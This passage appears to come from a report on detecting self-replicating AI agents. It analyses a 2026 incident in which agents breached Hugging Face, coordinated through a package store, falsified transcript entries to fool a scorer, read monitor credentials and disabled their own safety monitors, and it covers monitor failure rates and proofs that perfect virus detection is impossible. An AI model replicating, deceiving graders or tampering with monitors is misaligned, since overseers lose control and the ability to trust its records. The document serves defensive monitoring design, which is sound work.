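Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company only learned of the breach a week after it happened. That is fair, but the agents were visible for part of the 70 days between the first note and the public announcement. The staff who dealt with the alarm on 27 June worked out that agents were using the package store as a message board, but the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

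The alarm on 27 June was correct, but it came from a hacking test, where suspicious activity is normal, and staff let the test continue. It took another 23 days for OpenAI to identify its agents' role in the attack. In that time, a replicator that doubled every week would have grown about tenfold, and one that doubled every day would have grown by a factor of about eight million.

If a test ended when the alarm went off, 27 June would have counted as a success. Testers should therefore let a trial run until somebody stops the replicator. If a monitor detects 95% of replicators, analysts take 80% of those alarms seriously, and responders act in time on 90% of those, the whole system stops only about 68% of replicators.

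OpenAI's eventual discovery was also partly luck. The alarm on 19 July came from the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the alarm might not have gone off. Hugging Face's investigation had already found the address of OpenAI's package store, so the connection to OpenAI would probably have emerged anyway, but perhaps later.

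The wiki incident mentioned earlier is a clearer example of a miss. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the site over two months. Two outside researchers found them in late August by searching the open web. The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's is circumstantial, mostly account names and traffic from a cloud service that OpenAI uses. The article adds that automated detection has never found such a breakout at OpenAI or Anthropic, which seems too strong given the alarm on 19 July. Still, nobody can calculate a monitor's miss rate from only the incidents it reported.

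### Showing that the sensors are on

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it ran them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company had also left out the safeguards that block dangerous requests from customers, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. That is a good reason to switch off blocking, but not monitoring.

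OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The new message board dates from 8 July and the breach happened on 11 July, so the alert would probably have come between 8 and 10 July, at least nine days before the alert that led OpenAI to the agents.

There are reasons to be cautious about this estimate. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, OpenAI tested them on the same incident it had used to improve them. It also gave no false-alarm rate, and a sensitive enough monitor would catch anything. Even a perfect alert would have come almost two weeks after the 27 June alert, which did not stop the test. Still, the agents discussed their plans very openly in their reasoning,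 so it is believable that a monitor reading it would have noticed something.

A spot check might have worked too. Suppose OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents and 1,200 of them (4%) had used the message board. A reviewer who examined 75 agents at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one that used it. The review would have taken some effort, because many of the transcripts (the records of what each agent thought and did) ran to millions of words or word fragments.

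A monitor that catches 95% of replicators on the systems it watches, but watches only 60% of systems, catches 57% overall. To measure the overall rate, a tester has to plant replicators on systems chosen from a complete list, including those exempt from monitoring.

The tester also has to repeat the check, because a failed sensor and a network with no replicators both produce no alarms. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, a Reuters report, cites an unnamed source who said monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests of the models. Reuters could not establish whether this was linked to the breach, and OpenAI said the report contained inaccuracies but did not identify them. Sending a harmless test event through every sensor each day would reveal such a gap within a day, provided somebody checks that the alarm arrives.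 OpenAI plans automated tests of this kind.

Sensors can also fail because the system they monitor interferes with them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security tool. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine coding work, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. A test should therefore include tampering. The tester can switch off a sensor without warning the operators and measure how long they take to notice.

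### Checking the records and whoever reads them

An investigator who relies on a monitor's records needs to know that they are complete and true. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts from the incident, and at least 96 (about 7%) contained entries the agents had falsified. The agents wanted to deceive their test's automatic scorer, and apparently not human investigators. All the falsified entries METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

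OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring. It found that none of the observed attempts affected the records that OpenAI's graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different records. But METR's transcripts came from OpenAI, so a tester should not assume that a company's stored records are accurate just because its monitors received accurate ones.

Most of the transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity. To find out how much, METR picked 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. This is a good way to test any monitor that keeps two separate records, though 100 messages is a small sample. Even if METR had traced all 100, up to 3% of the board's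 messages could still have been missing from the transcripts.

Nobody could read all this material in six days, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced more than a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large part of the data while drawing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

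The AI reviewers were also too credulous. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another AI to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board. The monitor for Anthropic's programming agent, described earlier, made a similar mistake about approval.

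METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for this analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR saw no sign that its AI analyst had lied to protect the agents, but was not confident it could tell. An analyst based on a different model would be less likely to share the agents' assumptions. METR still thought the AI's help was worthwhile because people could not have done the work in the time available.

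The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried for its analysis refused to examine the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. It now advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it.

A rehearsal with realistic records would have revealed both problems. A tester could hide 30 known cases of unauthorised copying among thousands of ordinary transcripts, give them to the AI analyst, and count how many it reports and how many it explains away. If the analyst reports only 24 of the 30, investigators will not learn of about one in five replicators, even if the monitor records them all.

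## What no monitor can decide, and where the immune comparison fails

Testing can show how often a monitor is wrong, but no design can make it right about every program. Fred Cohen, who ran some of the earliest experiments with computer viruses, proved this in 1984 and published the proof three years later. The proof holds however much computing power the monitor has.

### Cohen's proof

In Cohen (1987), *Computer Viruses*, a virus is a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof starts by supposing that a perfect detector exists and then derives a contradiction:

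1. The perfect detector examines any program, always finishes, and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
2. The detector is itself a program, so somebody can build it into another one. The new program runs the detector on its own code. If the answer is "virus", it stops. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects another program.
3. Either answer is therefore wrong. A program called a virus infects nothing, and a program called harmless spreads.

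Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same conclusion from Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody attaches an infection routine to the end of a harmless program. The combined program spreads only if the harmless part finishes, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem.

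*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when Pérez-Acle wrote. It passes every test of up to a million steps, but nobody can yet certify it as safe.

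Cohen extended the argument to detectors that judge behaviour. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, can also produce a new version of itself, and that makes it a virus by Cohen's definition. Whether it reproduces itself depends on its input, so the detector would have to judge the input by its appearance, which the original proof rules out.

The virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev objected in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* that this definition is too broad to be useful, since it also covers a file manager when someone uses it to copy itself. A narrower definition would be more practical, but it would still not make a perfect detector possible, because Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a perfect test for any non-trivial property of what programs do.

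### Viruses that are hard to identify even with a sample

Cohen's proof does not rule out a perfect detector for each individual virus, and Cohen thought that every virus could be detected by some scheme. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) describes an exception. Part of the virus can change into any program, so for every proposed detector, some form of the virus contains that detector and does the opposite of what the detector's answer implies. Even someone who had captured the virus and understood it completely could not write an error-free detector for it.

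The result holds even if a detector is allowed to mistake a different virus for this one. But the unavoidable mistakes are trivial, because a detector could flag everything built like the virus, including some versions that never spread, which no user would object to losing.

Antivirus software usually has the narrower job of recognising a known virus of limited length. Spinellis (2003) proved that even this can be very slow if the virus mutates and the detector must never be wrong. The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

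Spinellis's hypothetical virus carries a logical formula, a counter, and a record of whether any combination of true and false values has satisfied the formula so far. Each generation tests the next combination and adds one to the counter. After the last combination, a form of the virus marked "true" can exist only if the formula has a solution. A detector that could always tell whether that form belongs to the virus would therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

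A formula with 50 variables has about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, which a computer testing a billion a second would finish in 13 days. With 80 variables it would need 38 million years. Cleverer methods solve many formulas much faster, but satisfiability is NP-complete, one of a large class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case. Spinellis also describes a simple alternative, in which a detector flags any program that carries the virus's copying rule, whatever its counter and note contain. This takes time proportional to the length of the program, and the only false alarms it adds are for versions that could never arise from the virus.

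### What the proofs leave open

All these proofs allow for a detector that is wrong about only one program in a billion. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs built to defeat the checker rather than being typical of programs. That is only partly reassuring, since someone may design a replicator to defeat its monitor. Still, existing monitors raise false alarms far more often than these proofs require.

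Pérez-Acle also points out that an observer can confirm every violation of a prohibition as it happens, but no period of good behaviour proves that a program will never violate it. If BobClaw runs for a year without copying itself, that is useful evidence, but the monitor should still keep checking it.

Whether a program will replicate within a set time limit is decidable, because the checker can run the program for that long and see. But a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs. To check an agent, it would also have to know in advance which e-mails and websites the agent would read.

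Real computers have finite memory, so in theory a checker could run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. Evans notes that this is hopeless in practice. A computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory has 2<sup>131,072</sup> possible states, a number with 39,457 digits.

Restricting what programs can do is more practical than predicting their behaviour. Cohen showed that a virus cannot spread between users who share nothing, or infect a machine that can only display files. He considered complete isolation the only provably safe policy, but recognised that it was unacceptable to people who wanted to benefit from one another's work.

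One of Cohen's compromises is to count how many times information has passed from one user to another and make it unusable beyond a limit. A hosting company could similarly record each agent's generation and refuse to start a copy of a copy without the owner's approval. This would enforce the rule that permission to replicate is not inherited. The company would have to keep the count itself, because a copy could alter its own files, and the count would restart at any other company that did not share it.

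Evans describes another restriction, in which the system runs a suspicious program but redirects its changes to temporary files and later deletes them. No theorem prevents such a system from blocking a precisely defined action every time, but it is hard to define the action so that blocking it doesn't also block useful work.

Systems that run only approved code avoid the undecidable question. They check whether a file is on a list, which is easy because the check depends on the file's contents and not its future behaviour. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work from a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, without classifying every other program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, similarly recommend building AI systems from operations already proved safe.

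An approved list is probably the best protection available for a server that runs a few fixed programs, but it protects much less well against agents. Cohen observed that data and programs are not basically different, because an interpreter can treat data as instructions. OpenClaw could be on the list while the text files it reads contain instructions to make copies. The list would have to restrict the agent's tools as well, for instance by approving only a version of OpenClaw that cannot rent servers. BobClaw then couldn't copy itself even when Alice asked it to.

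DigitalOcean's main obstacle to detecting unauthorised copies of BobClaw is missing information rather than undecidability. Even a perfect detector of copying would not reveal what Alice had permitted. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has the rule, access to the code and unlimited time, so its only difficulty is computation.

### Whether anyone can monitor advanced AI

In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that nobody can reliably monitor advanced AI, even if the monitor is itself an AI. He uses "monitoring" to mean predicting a system's capabilities and their unsafe effects before they appear.

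Some of the arguments concern human limits. People react too slowly and understand too little to supervise a system that is faster and more intelligent than they are. Others would apply to any monitor:

- New capabilities may emerge that nobody thought to test for.
- A system may cooperate until it is powerful enough to stop, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn".
- Some processes may be so complex that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them.
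- Whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it, a secret way to change its output, that no efficient test will find.

Yamakawa, a director of ALIGN, which is developing the AI Immune System plan, replied in February 2026 with *Does an AI Society Need an Immune System?* Yamakawa accepts Yampolskiy's conclusions but estimates that about a third of the arguments depend on human limits and no longer apply when AI does the monitoring. The rest still apply, but an AI monitor could respond much faster once something went wrong. ALIGN adds that the monitors should have more computing power than the agents they watch.

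Yampolskiy's claim is less of a problem for a replication monitor than it sounds, because the monitor can recognise copying without predicting every new capability. For example, if a hidden backdoor made a model start copying itself, a hosting company could still see the new servers. Most of the arguments for the claim show that prediction is difficult but don't prove it impossible. The backdoor result is an exception because it rests on a mathematical proof. The argument about emergence is partly circular, because Yampolskiy defines emergent properties as unpredictable.

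UK AISI's tests recorded a rise in the ability to replicate over more than two years, which gave defenders some warning. Yampolskiy could fairly answer that tests reveal only the abilities their designers look for. A designer who doesn't foresee a new way of replicating may put a monitor's sensors in the wrong places.

Yamakawa rightly separates detection from prediction but overestimates the advantages of AI monitors. Speed has limited value against replicators that take nearly an hour to copy themselves. Problems of understanding also remain when the reviewer is an AI, as METR found with its AI analysts. Yampolskiy warns that a monitor intelligent enough to understand advanced AI could itself become hard to control, which is a good reason not to give it the power to shut systems down.

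The argument that an imperfect defence still helps is stronger. If each copy makes three others before it shuts down, and the monitor removes half of all copies before they reproduce, each generation is 1.5 times the size of the last instead of three times. A single copy then leads to about 58 copies in the tenth new generation, instead of about 59,000. If the monitor removed more than two thirds of copies, the population would shrink.

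This holds only if the misses are random. If the monitor never detects one variety of replicator, that variety keeps tripling as though there were no monitor. The monitor's benefit also has to exceed the damage from false alarms. Yamakawa's comparison of having no AI immune system to having a body without one fails because the internet already has defences. A person without any immunity soon dies, but the internet has operated for decades with antivirus software, abuse teams and firewalls, and a new monitor has to improve on those.

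### Where the comparison with immunity holds

Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997), in *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, list eleven principles of immunity that they think should guide designers. Distributed detectors, diversity and acceptance of imperfect detection are on the list, and elsewhere in the paper they also praise immune memory. Experience with LISYS, the network monitor that Hofmeyr and Forrest built, gives some support to all four ideas:

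| Feature | Result in LISYS | Limit for a replication monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed detectors | It worked without a central controller | Slow growth may be visible only when sensors pool their counts |
| Memory | Detection of previously encountered intruders rose from 25% to 75% | A copy whose files have changed may not match the stored pattern |
| Diversity | Different encodings improved detection of near-normal intruders up to threefold | Monitors built on the same AI model share its blind spots |
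| Tolerance of error | Ignoring isolated matches cut false alarms almost tenfold | A missed replicator keeps multiplying |

These are sound engineering principles, but none of them depends on biology. A designer could justify each one by the need to avoid a single point of failure or to limit false alarms. The analogy is a useful source of ideas, but those ideas have to pass the same tests as any others.

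### Where it breaks down

The body's own proteins change slowly, so what a T cell learns in the thymus usually remains true, but software changes constantly. If a company has 3,000 programs and each gets one update a month, the monitor's definition of self has to change about 100 times a day. Software publishers can announce and sign their updates, so a monitor can revise its record of what is normal from those announcements instead of waiting to see what becomes common. But no publisher announces the daily changes to BobClaw's memory, so the monitor needs some steadier measure for agents, such as how many instances are running.

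Immune cells also have privileged access. They circulate through most of the body, and other cells help them by displaying fragments of internal proteins on their surfaces. Monitors get no such help on rented servers unless somebody requires it, so a designer has to negotiate access before choosing sensors. Hosting companies could require each agent, as a condition of service, to have a permission record the monitor can read. The record should come from the owner or a registry, since a dishonest agent could display a false one.

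Immune cells can be infected despite their privileged access, and Somayaji and colleagues note that these cells have to protect one another. Monitors need similar protection, and somebody has to watch for sensors that stop reporting.

Somayaji and colleagues think the most important limit of the analogy is probably that immunity serves survival, while computer security also has to protect confidentiality. Unlike a T cell inspecting a protein, a monitor that reads a user's requests may expose private details about their health or finances. This should influence which data the sensors collect and how long the operator keeps them. A less accurate monitor may be the better choice if it reads much less.

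Evolution tuned the immune system over hundreds of millions of years, as animals with badly tuned defences tended to die before they could reproduce. Even so, autoimmune disease persists. No company can develop a monitor by letting thousands of networks fail, so designers have no reason to assume that a threshold or response copied from biology will suit computers. They have to base thresholds on the measured consequences of each setting, test them with planted replicators and release changes in stages.

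Microbes evolve quickly, but they cannot study a defence and plan around it. *The Immune System as Anti-Optimizer*, a blog post whose author disclaims expertise in immunology, suggests that immune systems can contain faster-evolving microbes because they have far more resources and each microbe is comparatively simple. An AI replicator, however, may be as capable as its monitor. Air and colleagues expect AI to make self-spreading programs better at adapting to evade detection and at surviving defenders' responses.

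This affects what a monitor should measure and how much its operator should publish. Signs that a replicator is using something it needs, such as computing power or access to a model, are more dependable than signs it could easily avoid leaving. Cohen recognised in 1987 that an attacker who knew a threshold could stay below it, but that doing so could slow the virus considerably. A threshold can therefore be useful even if it never triggers an alarm.

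Developers should also be careful about using a monitor's alarms to train the models it watches. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites evidence that monitoring a model's written reasoning can reveal misconduct, but that training against such a monitor can lead the model to hide it. The body faces a cruder version of this problem, since microbes that escape its defences leave more descendants.

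The immune system often controls an infection without eliminating it. The chickenpox virus stays in nerve cells for life and can return decades later as shingles. The body can survive this, but a monitor's operator has to decide whether to remove every copy or keep the population small. If the population doubles every three hours, one surviving copy could become 256 within a day. If it takes a month to double, a few survivors may do less harm than shutting down thousands of lawful servers to find them.

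The choice also affects cleanup. Cohen warned that if a system keeps running during virus removal, the remaining copies can reinfect the parts already cleaned. The operator can prevent this by isolating one group of machines at a time, cleaning it, and reconnecting it only when the copies elsewhere can no longer reach it.
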